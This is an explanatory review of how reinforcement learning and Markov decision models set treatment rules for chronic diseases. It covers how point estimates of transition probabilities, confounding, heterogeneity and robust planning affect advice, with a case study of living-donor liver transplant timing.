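# Reinforcement learning for medical treatment decisions: the safety problem of point estimates

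## How treatment models are built, and how a single estimate can mislead

Doctors who treat a long-running illness such as diabetes, HIV infection or liver disease decide every few weeks or months, based on the latest test results, whether to start a treatment or wait. The patient's condition at each decision depends partly on the earlier ones. Researchers in operations research, statistics and computer science try to compute good rules for such sequences of decisions. Some build a mathematical model of how the disease progresses and calculate the best rule for that model. Others use reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which a computer program learns from real or simulated experience which actions lead to good long-term results.

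Trials alone cannot supply these rules, as Denton explains in *Optimization of Sequential Decision Making for Chronic Diseases* (2018). Patients with a chronic disease need years of follow-up, recruitment is hard and expensive, and nobody could run trials of every rule a doctor might follow. A model can compare the rules on a computer, but it requires the probability that a patient with a certain test result will get worse in the next period, and the amount by which a drug lowers that probability. Modellers usually take these numbers from records of a large population and enter them as point estimates, meaning single best values without their margins of error. The resulting rule is the best one if the point estimates are exactly true of the patient being treated. They are never exactly true, and the safety problem is how much harm the errors do and to which patients.

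Denton searched PubMed, the index of medical papers, for the years 2007 to 2017 and found more than 7,500 articles that used Markov chains, the standard mathematical description of patients moving between health states. Models that also choose the treatment were much rarer. Frommeyer, Gilbert and colleagues (2025) counted reinforcement learning studies in *Reinforcement Learning and Its Clinical Applications Within Healthcare*, a systematic review of work published from January 2014 to December 2024. Their search returned 1,594 articles, of which 46 met their criteria. Most of the 46 concerned critical care or endocrinology (chiefly diabetes), and publication rose sharply around 2020 and 2021. The true number is certainly higher, because the reviewers left out IEEE Xplore and arXiv, where engineers and computer scientists publish much of their work. They also did not pool effects across studies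 or formally assess bias within them, so the review provides very little evidence of how well the resulting treatment rules work.

### Rules for treating a patient over time

In statistics, a dynamic treatment regime is a sequence of decision rules, one for each stage of care, that use the patient's treatments and measurements so far to choose the next treatment (Chakraborty and Murphy, *Dynamic Treatment Regimes*, 2014). *Reinforcement Learning in Modern Biostatistics* (2022), a survey of the methods, lists the components: the decision times, the options available at each, the patient information that may inform the decision, the rules that link this information to an option, and the outcome the whole sequence is meant to improve.

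One of the survey's examples is a weight-loss study in which investigators randomised participants to a mobile app alone or the app with coaching. They checked progress at weeks 2, 4 and 8, and anyone who had lost at least half a pound a week on average continued as before. They randomised the others again, to a modest addition (supportive text messages) or a vigorous one (text messages together with coaching or meal replacements). One regime in the study is to start with the app and add text messages if weight loss is too slow. Statisticians call this design a sequential multiple assignment randomised trial, and the survey treats it as the gold standard for developing regimes because chance determines the treatment at every stage. Such trials are much less common than hospital records and other observational data, where doctors chose the treatments.

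Here, "optimal" means best on average. The statistician Susan Murphy, who pioneered the estimation of such regimes, defined the best decision rules as those that produce the highest mean response at the end of the period. *A Tutorial on Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimes* likewise describes the optimal regime as the one that gives the greatest benefit "on average if followed by the entire population of interest". The tutorial also notes that a treatment with a negligible effect over all patients may still help some of them a good deal, which is the reason for tailoring treatment. But a regime can tailor treatment only to the information its rules use, so patients who differ only in ways that nobody recorded get the same treatment, chosen for their average response.

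### The Markov decision process

To compute an optimal regime, most modellers write the problem as a Markov decision process (MDP). Steimle and Denton describe its parts in *Markov Decision Processes for Screening and Treatment of Chronic Diseases*. States describe the patient's condition, for example a score for the severity of liver disease. Actions are the available treatments, including waiting. Transition probabilities give the chance of moving from each state to each other state in one period under each action, and a table of them is called a transition matrix. Rewards put a value on each period, often in quality-adjusted life-years (QALYs), which count a year in full health as 1 and scale it down towards 0, the value of death, as quality of life falls. The modeller also chooses the length of a period, which varies with the disease. It is a day in one well-known liver transplant model,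 a month in a model of when to start HIV therapy, and a year in a model of blood pressure and cholesterol drugs for people with diabetes.

A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state. Finding the best one looks hopeless at first, because the number of policies is astronomical, but there is a shortcut that works backwards from the end. Write $V_t(s)$ for the best total reward that a patient in state $s$ can expect from period $t$ onwards. Then

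$$V_t(s)=\max_a\Big\{r_t(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p_t(s'\mid s,a)\,V_{t+1}(s')\Big\}.$$

This is the Bellman recursion. Here $r_t(s,a)$ is the reward for the present period under action $a$, $p_t(s'\mid s,a)$ is the probability that the patient moves to state $s'$ next, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor that makes later years count slightly less (health economists commonly use 0.97 a year). The modeller fixes the values at the final period, then works back to the present one period at a time, computing the best action in every state. This procedure, called backward induction, is exact, so if the probabilities and rewards are right, no policy does better than the one it finds.

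The shortcut depends on the Markov property, which means that the next state may depend only on the present state and action. A patient who has had one heart attack runs a higher risk of another, so modellers must include any relevant history in the state. The number of states grows quickly as variables are added. In the diabetes model that Steimle and Denton describe, a living patient's state consists of total cholesterol, HDL cholesterol and systolic blood pressure, each at one of four levels, and a yes or no for each of six drugs. That makes $4^3\times 2^6=4{,}096$ states, and every further drug doubles the number.

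### Where the probabilities come from

Modellers estimate the transition probabilities by counting. Suppose that the records contain 200 occasions on which a patient had medium cholesterol and somebody measured it again a year later, and that the second reading was medium 150 times, low 30 times and high 20 times. The estimates are 0.75, 0.15 and 0.10. In general, if $N(s,a,s')$ is the number of recorded moves from $s$ to $s'$ under action $a$,

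$$\hat p(s'\mid s,a)=\frac{N(s,a,s')}{\sum_{j}N(s,a,j)}.$$

This intuitive formula gives the maximum likelihood estimate. The logarithm of the probability of seeing exactly these counts is $\sum_{s'}N(s,a,s')\log p(s'\mid s,a)$ plus a constant, and among all sets of probabilities that add up to one, the proportions above make it largest. A proportion $p$ from $n$ observations has a margin of error of roughly $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, which is about 0.02 for the 0.10 in the example. The Bellman recursion has no term for this margin, and most modellers drop it at this point.

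For the diabetes model, the researchers counted transitions in the records of 663 patients at the Mayo Clinic. They assumed that the two cholesterol measures and blood pressure change independently of one another, so they needed only three tables of 16 probabilities each. Otherwise they would have had to estimate a single 64-by-64 table, with 4,096 entries, from the same 663 people. Steimle and Denton say that this shortage of data motivated the assumption, although they add that the correlations between the risk factors are fairly low. The model also used mortality tables for deaths from unrelated causes and published risk equations for heart attacks and strokes. Some of those equations give a ten-year risk, which the modeller must convert to a yearly risk by assuming a constant rate, and Steimle and Denton think this probably overstates the yearly figure. A finished model therefore combines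 estimates of quite different quality, and backward induction treats them all as equally certain.

### Planning on a model and learning from experience

Most of the work on liver transplantation and the early work on diabetes used this approach, estimating a model and then solving it exactly. Yu, Liu and Nemati (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, call such methods planning. Planning requires a complete description of the transitions and rewards, which they consider unrealistic in most applications.

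Reinforcement learning in the narrower sense does without the description. The best-known method, Q-learning, keeps a running estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the long-run value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and choosing well thereafter. Each observed step, in which a patient in state $s$ received $a$, earned a reward $r$ and arrived in $s'$, moves the estimate a little:

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\alpha\big[r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\big].$$

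The term in square brackets is the difference between the value implied by the step and the current estimate, and $\alpha$ controls how far the estimate moves. The steps can come from a simulator, where the program can try any treatment, or from old records, where it can learn only from what doctors did.

In practice, the two approaches are not clearly separate. *Development and validation of a reinforcement learning algorithm*, a study of mechanical ventilation in intensive care, grouped 44 clinical measurements into 650 states and used an explicit transition matrix. The disease does not determine the method either. *Liver transplant donor-recipient matching with offline reinforcement learning* trained an algorithm on the records of 43,595 transplant candidates, which contained nearly 215,000 decision points.

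Learning directly from patient data removes the need for a transition matrix, but not the problem with point estimates. A learned value function is itself estimated from limited data, and the policy chooses the treatment with the highest estimated value as though the estimates were true. The statistical version of Q-learning for two-stage trials is an example. The analyst defines $Q_2$ as the expected outcome given the patient's history and the second treatment, and $Q_1$ as the expected outcome given the first treatment and the best possible second one. If both functions were known, the optimal regime would be to pick the treatment with the highest value at each stage, as *Optimising dynamic treatment regimens using sequential multiple assignment randomised trials data* explains. Because they are unknown, the analyst fits them by regression, starting with the last stage. *Who will benefit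 from antidepressants in the acute treatment of bipolar depression?* therefore describes Q-learning as an extension of regression to several stages, and Q-learning shares regression's weaknesses. *Modified interactive Q-learning for attenuating the impact of model misspecification* notes that the analyst must specify the form of the Q-function correctly at each stage, and that analysts commonly make it linear.

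Yu and colleagues note that tabular Q-learning, the simplest form of the algorithm, converges to the true values if the learning rate is suitable and the program visits every pair of state and action infinitely often. No hospital archive comes close to that coverage, because it holds few or no cases for many combinations of condition and treatment.

### What can be wrong with the estimate

The most obvious fault is sampling error, which comes from limited data. It shrinks inversely with the square root of the number of observations, so quadrupling the observations halves it. The error varies greatly between rows of a transition matrix because patients spend far more time in some conditions than in others. The rare conditions are often the dangerous ones. Records of the sickest liver patients, for example, are sparse. Yet the recursion uses a point estimate from six patients in the same way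 as one from six thousand.

Unmeasured confounding arises when something missing from the records influenced both the treatment and the outcome. Denton illustrates confounding in general with blood pressure medication. People who take it tend to have high blood pressure, so a naive comparison with people who don't would suggest that the drug causes the condition. An analyst who has the earlier blood pressure readings can correct for that. The problem is worse when the reason for treatment was never recorded. In an invented example, equal numbers of patients are frail and sturdy, and doctors can see frailty at the bedside, but it is absent from the records. A drug cuts deaths from 40% to 30% among the frail and from 10% to 5% among the sturdy. Doctors give it to 80% of the frail and 20% of the sturdy. In the records, 25% of treated patients die, compared with 16% of untreated patients, so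 a drug that helps both groups looks harmful. An algorithm trained on these records will learn to withhold the drug, and more records of the same kind will make the estimate more precise without correcting it.

A treatment can also look more effective than it is because of who receives it. Steimle and Denton note that patients who start blood pressure drugs usually have higher than normal readings and may show a larger relative fall than the general population would. A modeller who applies that fall to everyone overstates the drugs' effect.

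Over-optimism is less familiar, and it enters at the moment of choice. Imagine ten treatments that are all equally good. An analyst estimates the value of each from separate data, without bias but with a standard error of 1, and picks the one that looks best. On average the winner will look about 1.5 units better than it is, since the largest of ten independent draws from a standard normal distribution has an expected value of 1.54. No single estimate is biased. The bias comes from taking the maximum, which favours whichever treatment had the luckiest data. In symbols,

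$$E\big[\max_i \hat q_i\big]\;\ge\;\max_i E\big[\hat q_i\big].$$

Both the Bellman recursion and the Q-learning update take a maximum over estimates and use it to compute the value of the preceding period. If new errors of the same size arose at two successive stages, each with ten equal options, the value reported at the start would be about 3 units too high. The effect is usually smaller because real treatments are rarely equally good and their estimation errors are rarely independent, so the figure of 1.5 only illustrates the mechanism. The benefit a computed policy shows on its own model is therefore a poor measure of the benefit patients will get. Checking it requires other data or off-policy evaluation, which estimates from old records how a new policy would have performed but has its own difficulties.

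The remaining problem is patient heterogeneity, meaning real differences between patients in how they progress or respond. Unlike sampling error, it does not shrink as the data grow, and this is the difference that matters most for safety. A transition probability of 10% may be an excellent estimate for the population but wrong for every individual patient.

### Two groups and one average

In an invented example of how this goes wrong, a disease has two equally large groups of patients that nobody can tell apart. Without treatment, patients in the slow group have a 2% chance of deteriorating in each period, and patients in the fast group have an 18% chance. A researcher follows many patients for one period and finds that 10% deteriorated.

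Each period before deterioration is worth 1. A patient who waits gets the present period and, with probability $1-p$, is in the same position the next period, so the value of waiting satisfies $V=1+(1-p)V$, which gives $V=1/p$. The true value of waiting is therefore 50 periods for the slow group and 5.6 for the fast group, but the pooled rate gives 10 for everyone.

Suppose treatment is worth 9 periods to any patient. The point estimate for waiting is 10 periods, so the point-estimate policy (the policy that is optimal if the point estimates are exactly true) is to wait. Waiting is much the better choice for the slow group. Patients in the fast group, however, get 5.6 periods instead of 9, a loss of more than a third. This loss is hidden in the average over all patients, for whom waiting is worth 27.8 periods.

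Now suppose treatment is worth 12 periods. The pooled value of waiting is still 10, so the point-estimate policy is to treat everyone immediately. This time the fast group gains, but each patient in the slow group loses 38 periods. The policy is also worse for the average patient, whom the pooled model was supposed to serve, because treating everyone yields an average of 12 periods and treating no one would have yielded 27.8.

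This happens because the value of waiting is not a straight-line function of the rate. The average of 1/0.02 and 1/0.18 is 27.8, whereas 1 divided by the average rate is 10. Whenever the value curves in this way, putting the average rate into the formula understates the average value, and estimating the average rate more precisely doesn't help. With 20,000 patients, the researcher would estimate the pooled rate at 10%, give or take 0.2 percentage points. Ten times as many patients would narrow that margin but change neither recommendation.

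Following the same people over time would reveal the two groups. The fast group would drop out first, so those still well would increasingly belong to the slow group. The share deteriorating each period would fall from 10% in the first to 9.3% in the second and 4.3% in the eleventh, while a model with a single constant rate implies 10% throughout. From this, the researcher could work out that waiting is worth 27.8 on average, and would switch from treating everyone to having everyone wait when treatment is worth 12. But the fast group would then lose 6.4 periods each, because the researcher still couldn't tell which group a new patient is in.

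### Why finer groups are only a partial answer

If some measurement does separate the groups, the obvious remedy is to estimate a model for each, but every split leaves fewer patients per estimate. Steimle and Denton describe the same trade-off for a model's states. Dividing blood pressure or cholesterol more finely represents patients more faithfully but leaves fewer observed transitions for estimating each probability. The ventilation study faced this trade-off too. Its designers wanted many states to capture detail, and used a statistical criterion to stop adding them before each had too little data.

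Chen, Shi and Pu (2022), in *Data-pooling Reinforcement Learning for Personalized Healthcare Intervention*, studied follow-up calls and visits that aim to prevent readmission after hospital discharge. Their hospital data covered about 20,000 patients, but once they had sorted the patients into classes, each with its own risks and responses, each class held only dozens. They criticise what they call the estimate-then-optimize approach, in which an analyst estimates the parameters for a class and then solves for the best policy as if those estimates were exact. With so few observations, they argue, this can lead to highly suboptimal policies.

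In the two-group example, splitting the groups can help or hurt. Suppose the researcher can now tell the groups apart but has only 24 patients in each, and treatment is worth 9, so the right advice is to treat whenever the true rate is above 11.1%. The fast group's estimate will fall below that threshold, making the advice wrong, in about 17% of samples. The slow group's advice will be wrong in about 1%. Splitting is clearly better here, because the pooled policy gives the fast group the wrong advice every time. But if the true rates were 9.5% and 10.5%, everyone should wait, and a pooled estimate from thousands of patients would almost always lead to that advice. Separate estimates from 24 patients each would wrongly favor treatment in 40% and 47% of samples respectively. The resulting loss would be small, at most a period and a half per patient, but it would be caused by the splitting itself.

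In practice, an analyst does not know which of these situations holds. A natural compromise is to borrow some information from other patients without treating them as identical. Chen and colleagues propose an algorithm that does this while learning a policy for a target class as patients arrive. It weights historical data from other populations by how much the borrowing should improve decisions, whereas conventional methods set the weight by how much it improves prediction. Chen and colleagues measure performance by regret, the shortfall against the policy that would be best if the true parameters were known. In their case study, a simulation built from the hospital's records, learning from the target class alone led to 50% more regret than the best-performing method when only dozens of observations were available.

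Borrowing information on the basis of similar features is riskier. A regression across hospitals, for example, assumes that patients with the same recorded characteristics face the same risks and respond in the same way everywhere. Chen and colleagues doubt that this holds in healthcare, because hospitals differ in social conditions and other unrecorded factors. In their case study, such methods could perform more than forty times worse when the assumed model was wrong. Their own approach requires only that the populations respond in sufficiently similar ways, and it uses summary statistics, so hospitals need not share individual records. However, the evidence comes from a simulator and from phone calls, an intervention where experimenting does little harm. An unnecessary call wastes money and tires the patient, which is much less serious than an unnecessary transplant.

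### Planning for the worst case

Another response is to keep the estimates and change what the planner optimises. Denton asks how well an "optimal" policy from one fixed set of estimates will work in practice. Steimle and Denton call for models that perform well under a variety of assumptions without being overly conservative, and suggest robust dynamic programming as a starting point.

Instead of one transition matrix, the planner specifies an uncertainty set, the collection of models or transition probabilities that he or she regards as possible. It might contain every set of probabilities that lies within the margin of error of the counts. A policy then has two scores. Its nominal performance is the expected result under the point estimate, and its worst-case performance is the expected result under the least favourable member of the set. The robust policy is the one with the best worst-case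 performance. If $U_t(s,a)$ is the set of possible probabilities for the patient's next state after action $a$ in state $s$, the planner finds that policy by solving

$$V_t(s)=\max_a\;\min_{p\in U_t(s,a)}\Big\{r_t(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s')\,V_{t+1}(s')\Big\}.$$

This is the Bellman recursion with one step added. Before comparing the actions, the planner computes each action's worst expected outcome by shifting as much probability towards the worst next states as the set allows. Theorists describe this step as a game in which the doctor picks the treatment and an opponent called nature then picks the probabilities. When every set contains only the point estimate, the method reduces to the ordinary recursion.

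Working backwards in this way is valid only under an assumption called rectangularity, which is that each row of the transition matrix can vary independently of the others. The planner can then find the worst case for each state and action separately. Without this assumption, the values in one row can limit the values in others, so the separate worst cases may not be possible together, and the problem becomes very hard to solve in general.

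Rectangularity suits sampling error fairly well, since the random errors in different rows are largely independent, but it suits patient heterogeneity badly, because a single patient's rates in different states are related. For example, a disease might have a mild stage followed by a severe one, and two kinds of patient. One kind leaves the mild stage at 2% per period and the severe stage at 18%, and the other has these rates reversed. Both can expect 55.6 periods in all, so if treatment at the outset is worth 20 periods, nobody should have it. A rectangular set that allows either rate in either row also includes a patient who leaves both stages at 18% and can expect only 11.1 periods. No such patient exists, but the robust policy treats everyone to guard against this case.

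Guarding against the worst case involves a trade-off even when the worst case is real. In the original two-group example, a planner who regards both 2% and 18% as possible will treat everyone, because treatment is worth 9 periods and waiting gives only 5.6 at the higher rate. Compared with waiting, each patient in the fast group gains 3.4 periods, but each patient in the slow group loses 41. This trade-off depends on the size and shape of the uncertainty set. More data will narrow a set that reflects sampling error, but a set that reflects differences between patients should stay wide however much data there is. If unmeasured confounding has biased the estimate, a narrow set around it may not contain the true value.

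## Liver transplantation: when to use a living donor's organ

Transplantation is the only effective treatment for end-stage liver disease. Most donated livers come from people who have died, so patients join a waiting list and cannot know when an offer will arrive. Some patients also have a relative or friend willing to give part of a healthy liver. Surgeons remove a lobe from the donor and implant it in the patient, and both parts regrow within about two weeks. *The Optimal Timing of Living-Donor Liver Transplantation* (Alagoz, Maillart and colleagues, 2004) reports that the United States had 60 living liver donors in 1996 and 515 in 2001.

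With a living donor, the patient and her doctors can choose when to operate. Operating immediately gives up the time she could have lived with her own liver, and life after a transplant is limited too. If she waits too long, she may die or become so ill that the operation gains her less. Alagoz and colleagues looked for the timing that maximizes her total survival time before and after the transplant. The problem has one irreversible action and describes the patient's condition with a single number, so it is fairly easy to trace how an error in the estimates affects the advice.

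### Transplant or wait

The state in their model is the patient's MELD score (Model for End-Stage Liver Disease), which doctors calculate from three blood measurements: bilirubin, creatinine and clotting time. It runs from 6 to 40, and higher scores mean more severe disease. Every day the patient either has the transplant ($T$) or waits ($W$). With $V(h)$ as the greatest total reward she can expect at score $h$, the Bellman recursion becomes

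$$V(h)=\max\Big\{r(h,T),\;\;r(h,W)+\lambda\sum_{h'}P(h'\mid h)\,V(h')\Big\}.$$

Here $r(h,T)$ is her expected life after a transplant at score $h$, allowing for the risk of dying in surgery. Alagoz and colleagues set $r(h,W)$, the reward for a day of waiting, at one day of life. The sum covers tomorrow's possible scores $h'$ and death, which has a value of zero. The discount factor $\lambda$ corresponds to 0.99 a year. The model has no final period, so the same rule applies every day and the equation has no time index.

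Suppose a patient can expect 1,400 days of life after a transplant, whether she has it today or tomorrow. By waiting until tomorrow she gains one day with her own liver, but if she dies overnight she loses the 1,400 days. She breaks even when her chance of dying overnight is roughly 1 in 1,400, or about 0.07%. The decision therefore depends on whether a very small probability is slightly above or below this figure, and it takes a lot of data to tell. In 10,000 patient-days at a true rate of 0.07%, researchers would expect only seven deaths.

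### The control limit

One simple policy is to wait below a certain score, which Alagoz and colleagues call the control limit, and transplant at or above it. They proved that such a policy is optimal if the following conditions hold.

- The sicker the patient is today, the more likely she is to be at or beyond any given level of illness tomorrow, counting death as the worst level. Engineers call this property an increasing failure rate.
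- The same is true of the sicker living states when death is left out.
- From one score to the next, the proportional fall in life after transplant is no larger than the discounted rise in the daily probability of death:

$$\frac{r(h,T)-r(h+1,T)}{r(h,T)}\;\le\;\lambda\big[P(\text{death}\mid h+1)-P(\text{death}\mid h)\big].$$

Together they ensure that, as the patient gets sicker, the value of waiting falls faster than the value of a transplant. Once a transplant is the better choice, it therefore stays better at every higher score. Alagoz and colleagues also showed that if two diseases give the same life expectancy after transplant but one progresses faster, the faster one has a lower or equal control limit.

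None of the 840 versions of the problem solved with clinical data satisfied the conditions exactly, yet every optimal policy had a control limit. The transition probabilities nearly met the first two conditions, with violations of at most 0.023, but violations of the third reached about 0.12. The theorem thus describes the optimal policies well but does not guarantee a control limit for real data.

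Alagoz and colleagues used two data sources because neither was sufficient alone. They estimated survival after transplant from the records of 28,717 patients held by the United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS), which runs the American allocation system. Most of these records lacked laboratory values, so they estimated disease progression before transplant from the more detailed records of 3,009 patients at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center. They estimated a separate transition matrix for each disease group, and combined neighbouring MELD scores because the data were sparse.

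One of their examples is a 60-year-old woman with primary biliary cirrhosis, a disease of the bile ducts. With the best of ten donor organs, she should wait until her score rises above 14. For three lower-quality organs the limit is 16, and for the worst it is 20. She can expect to live less long after transplant with a poorer organ, so she has more reason to keep her own liver longer. Among otherwise similar patients offered the same organs, those with hepatitis B or C had the highest limits of the disease groups. In some cases with a very poor organ, the best policy was never to transplant.

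To calculate these thresholds, Alagoz and colleagues assumed that the donor is equally willing to donate at any time and that the patient receives no offers from deceased donors. They left out the risk to the donor. (By 2003, two people in the United States had died after donating.) They also counted days of life without adjusting for quality, because they knew of no quality weights for MELD scores. In *Choosing Among Living-Donor and Cadaveric Livers* (2007), they added offers from deceased donors. The patient can accept such an offer, decline it and use the living donor, or decline both and wait, as Alagoz sets out in his doctoral dissertation. The 2007 model also includes a penalty for using the living donor, who is typically a relative. Its best policy usually divides the states into at most three regions.

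### What 142 days can show

All these models assume that the transition matrix is known. Kaufman, Schaefer and Roberts (2017), in *Living-Donor Liver Transplantation Timing Under Ambiguous Health State Transition Probabilities*, examined what happens when the matrix is not known. They first reported the work in an extended abstract of the same title (Kaufman, Schaefer and Roberts, 2011) and believed it was the first medical application of robust dynamic programming.

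For hepatitis patients the matrix has 18 rows, one for each pair of MELD scores, and rests on 233,817 daily observations. They are very unevenly spread. MELD 10 has 61,499 and MELD 40 has 142, of which 14 are deaths. The point estimate of the daily probability of death at MELD 40 is therefore $14/142$, or 9.9%. For a proportion $\hat p$ from $n$ independent observations, a standard 95% interval that works reasonably well for small counts (the Wilson interval) is

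$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\;\pm\;z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}},\qquad z=1.96.$$

With $\hat p=0.099$ and $n=142$, the interval for the daily risk of death runs from about 6% to 16%. A patient who stayed at MELD 40 would live for 17 days on average at the lower risk and 6 days at the higher risk.

Even this interval is too narrow, because the 142 days are not 142 independent measurements. Patients do not have blood tests every day, so the researchers fitted cubic splines, which are smooth curves, through the measured scores and read a score off the curve for each day. *Incorporating Biological Natural History in Simulation Models* (Alagoz, Bryce and colleagues, 2005) presents this model of the disease. If a patient scores 34 on Monday and 40 the following Monday, the spline supplies the scores for the six days in between, and the researchers count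 every daily step in the matrix as an observed transition, although only two of the scores were measured. The 14 deaths were observed, but the number of days at MELD 40 depends partly on the curve. If the 142 days held only as much information as 50 independent ones (an invented figure), the interval would run from 4% to 21%.

Patients who reach MELD 40 are also unlikely to be typical, because many others die or have a transplant first. Kaufman and colleagues call this informed censoring, and no formula based on the counts can correct for it.

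The MELD 40 row hardly affects the transplant decision, though. Even a 6% daily risk of death is more than 80 times the break-even figure in the rough calculation above, so a patient at MELD 40 should have the transplant whatever the exact rate. The value of being at MELD 40 is then $r(40,T)$, which does not depend on the probability of dying while waiting. The uncertainty matters most in the middle of the scale, where deaths are rare and the best action is in doubt. In the hepatitis data, the lowest score with a recorded death is 18.

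### A set of possible matrices

Kaufman and colleagues replaced each row of the matrix with an uncertainty set and solved for the robust policy, with nature picking the worst probabilities after each decision to wait. To decide which probabilities belong in the set, they measured how far a candidate row $p$ lies from the estimated row $\hat p_s$ by its relative entropy:

$$D(p\,\|\,\hat p_s)=\sum_{s'}p(s')\log\frac{p(s')}{\hat p_s(s')}.$$

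This is zero when the rows are identical and grows as they diverge. The uncertainty set contains every row with $D(p\,\|\,\hat p_s)\le\beta(s)$. The limit $\beta(s)$ comes from a standard result in statistics. If the true row is $\tilde p_s$ and the estimate uses a large number $N_s$ of observations, then $2N_sD(\tilde p_s\,\|\,\hat p_s)$ approximately follows a chi-squared distribution. To include the true row with probability $\omega$, the planner therefore sets

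$$\beta(s)=\frac{F^{-1}_{k-1}(\omega)}{2N_s},$$

where $k$ is the number of different outcomes recorded from state $s$ and $F^{-1}_{k-1}$ is the inverse of the chi-squared distribution function with $k-1$ degrees of freedom.

At MELD 40, if death and survival were the only outcomes, a 95% set would have $\beta=3.84/284=0.0135$ and would include death probabilities from about 5% to 15%. With six possible outcomes, $\beta$ would be larger, and the set would include death probabilities up to 19%. At MELD 10, with 433 times as many observations, $\beta$ is 433 times smaller for the same number of outcomes. The worst-case probabilities in the set are also easy to compute. The computer multiplies each estimated probability by $e^{-v(s')/\gamma}$, where $v(s')$ is the value of the next state, and rescales the results to add up to one. The only unknown is $\gamma$, which the computer chooses so that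 the resulting probabilities lie on the edge of the set.

The set cannot include an outcome that is missing from the records, because zero multiplied by anything is still zero. No hepatitis patient in the data died on the day after a score below 18, so such a death has zero probability in the set at every confidence level. In the model, the worst that can happen to a patient at these scores is a move to a higher score, where she can still have the transplant.

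The confidence level also applies to each row separately. With $\omega=0.95$ and independent rows, the chance that all 18 true rows lie inside their sets is only 40%, and raising it to 95% would take $\omega=0.997$. The sets are too small in this respect. But the robust calculation assumes the worst member of every row's set at once, which is far less likely than a single bad row, so the resulting life expectancy is much more pessimistic than 95% suggests.

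### Why more ambiguity means an earlier transplant

Kaufman and colleagues use "ambiguity" to mean uncertainty about the probabilities themselves. They proved that as ambiguity increases, the robust policy still recommends a transplant in every state where it did before, and possibly in more. This result requires no conditions on the data.

Take two problems that differ only in the size of their uncertainty sets, with values $v_1$ for the smaller sets and $v_2$ for the larger. In the larger sets nature has every choice it had before and some new ones, so $v_2(s)\le v_1(s)$. The patient can always have the transplant, so $v_2(s)\ge r(s,T)$. If transplanting was optimal in state $s$ with the smaller sets, then $v_1(s)=r(s,T)$, and

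$$r(s,T)\;\le\;v_2(s)\;\le\;v_1(s)\;=\;r(s,T).$$

All the terms must be equal, so transplanting is still optimal. A point estimate is an uncertainty set with one member, so the robust policy never calls for waiting in a state where the point-estimate policy calls for a transplant.

The proof depends on Kaufman and colleagues treating the consequences of waiting as uncertain but life expectancy after a transplant as known. Extra caution can therefore only make waiting look worse. Robust planning also leads to earlier treatment in models of type 2 diabetes, but this isn't true in general. If life expectancy after a transplant were also uncertain, a cautious planner might prefer to delay the operation.

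The thresholds were much lower with 95% sets than with point estimates. Kaufman and colleagues solved the model for seven types of patient and seven organ qualities, discounting at 3% a year. For hepatitis, the average threshold fell from 26.8 to 18.8. For the group of alcoholic, autoimmune and bile-duct diseases, it fell from 17.1 to 12.8.

They look most closely at a 60-year-old woman with hepatitis and a donor organ of middling quality. Her threshold is 26 under the point estimates. It drops to 24 at a confidence level of just 0.2%, to 22 at 0.3%, and to 18 at 95%, and it is still 18 at 99.999%. That is the lowest score with a recorded death, and the threshold probably stops there as much because of the rule about missing outcomes as for any medical reason. Kaufman and colleagues also found that it would take about 14 times as much data for the two policies to agree at 95% confidence.

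### How the policies performed

A robust policy is useful only if it protects patients from errors that may actually occur. In their first test, Kaufman and colleagues moved a small probability $\alpha$ in each row to the worst outcome on record, which is death for every score from 18 upwards. The robust policy gave the 60-year-old patient a longer life expectancy once $\alpha$ reached 0.0008, and the point-estimate policy fell far behind as $\alpha$ increased to 0.01. Even an error of 0.0008 is not small, because an extra 0.08% risk of death each day adds up to a 25% risk over a year. The test also applies the same error to well-measured and poorly measured rows, always in the harmful direction. Kaufman and colleagues warn that the test is not statistically meaningful.

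In their second, better test, they took the estimated matrix as the truth and drew artificial data from it, with the same number of observations in each row as the real data. From each artificial data set alone, they computed a point-estimate policy and a robust policy. They then calculated the life expectancy each policy would produce under the true matrix, and repeated this 10,000 times. The table shows the average shortfall from the best possible policy, as a range over the 49 combinations of patient and organ.

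| Disease group | Loss with point-estimate policy | Loss with robust policy (95% sets) |
|---|---|---|
| Hepatitis B and C | 0.12% to 0.47% | 1.98% to 13.33% |
| Alcoholic, autoimmune and bile-duct diseases | 0.05% to 0.20% | 1.64% to 4.55% |

For the 60-year-old patient with a starting score of 6, the best policy gives 2,768 discounted days. The point-estimate policy loses about 3 days on average and the robust policy loses 275. The correct threshold is 26, and the point-estimate policies averaged 27.2. The robust policies averaged 19.0, so she would receive the transplant when she could still have lived for months with her own liver. Both were far better than operating at once, which would roughly halve her life expectancy.

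The robust policy rarely did better in individual repetitions either, which matters because an average may be the wrong test of a policy designed for bad cases. Across the hepatitis cases, it matched or beat the point-estimate policy in at most 2.7% of repetitions, and for the 60-year-old patient it never did. Smaller uncertainty sets reduced the robust policy's losses. At a confidence level of 0.5%, its average loss for the 60-year-old fell to 2.1% and it beat the point-estimate policy in 31% of repetitions, but the point-estimate policy still lost only 0.13% on average.

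The result also partly addresses the concern about interpolated days. With one-fifth of the data, the point-estimate policy lost 1.26% and the robust policy lost 10.25%. So even if the splines had made the data look five times as informative as they were, the point-estimate policy would still lose less from sampling error than the robust policy would from being conservative.

However, the experiment includes only sampling error. Every artificial patient follows the same matrix, her score is measured every day, and the Markov property holds exactly. The experiment therefore doesn't account for hepatitis patients who progress at different speeds from the same score, or for the bias introduced when transplants removed the patients doctors were most worried about from the data. It still supports the narrower conclusion that, with this much data, random error in the transition matrix is a weak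 reason to transplant early.

### What patients and doctors did

In practice, transplants happen earlier than the point-estimate policy recommends. Sandikci, Nemati Proon and colleagues (2008), in *Are Living-Donor Liver Transplants Timed to Maximize Life Expectancy?*, compared a related model with the records of 387 patients who had cirrhotic diseases. About 85% received their transplant at a MELD score lower than the model's recommended score, and the predicted loss of life expectancy averaged 1,310 days. This figure should be treated with caution, because in the tables that Kaufman and colleagues later published for a very similar group of diseases, even a transplant at MELD 6 reduces life expectancy by no more than about 630 discounted days. Discounting may explain part of the gap, but the estimated harm depends a good deal on the model.

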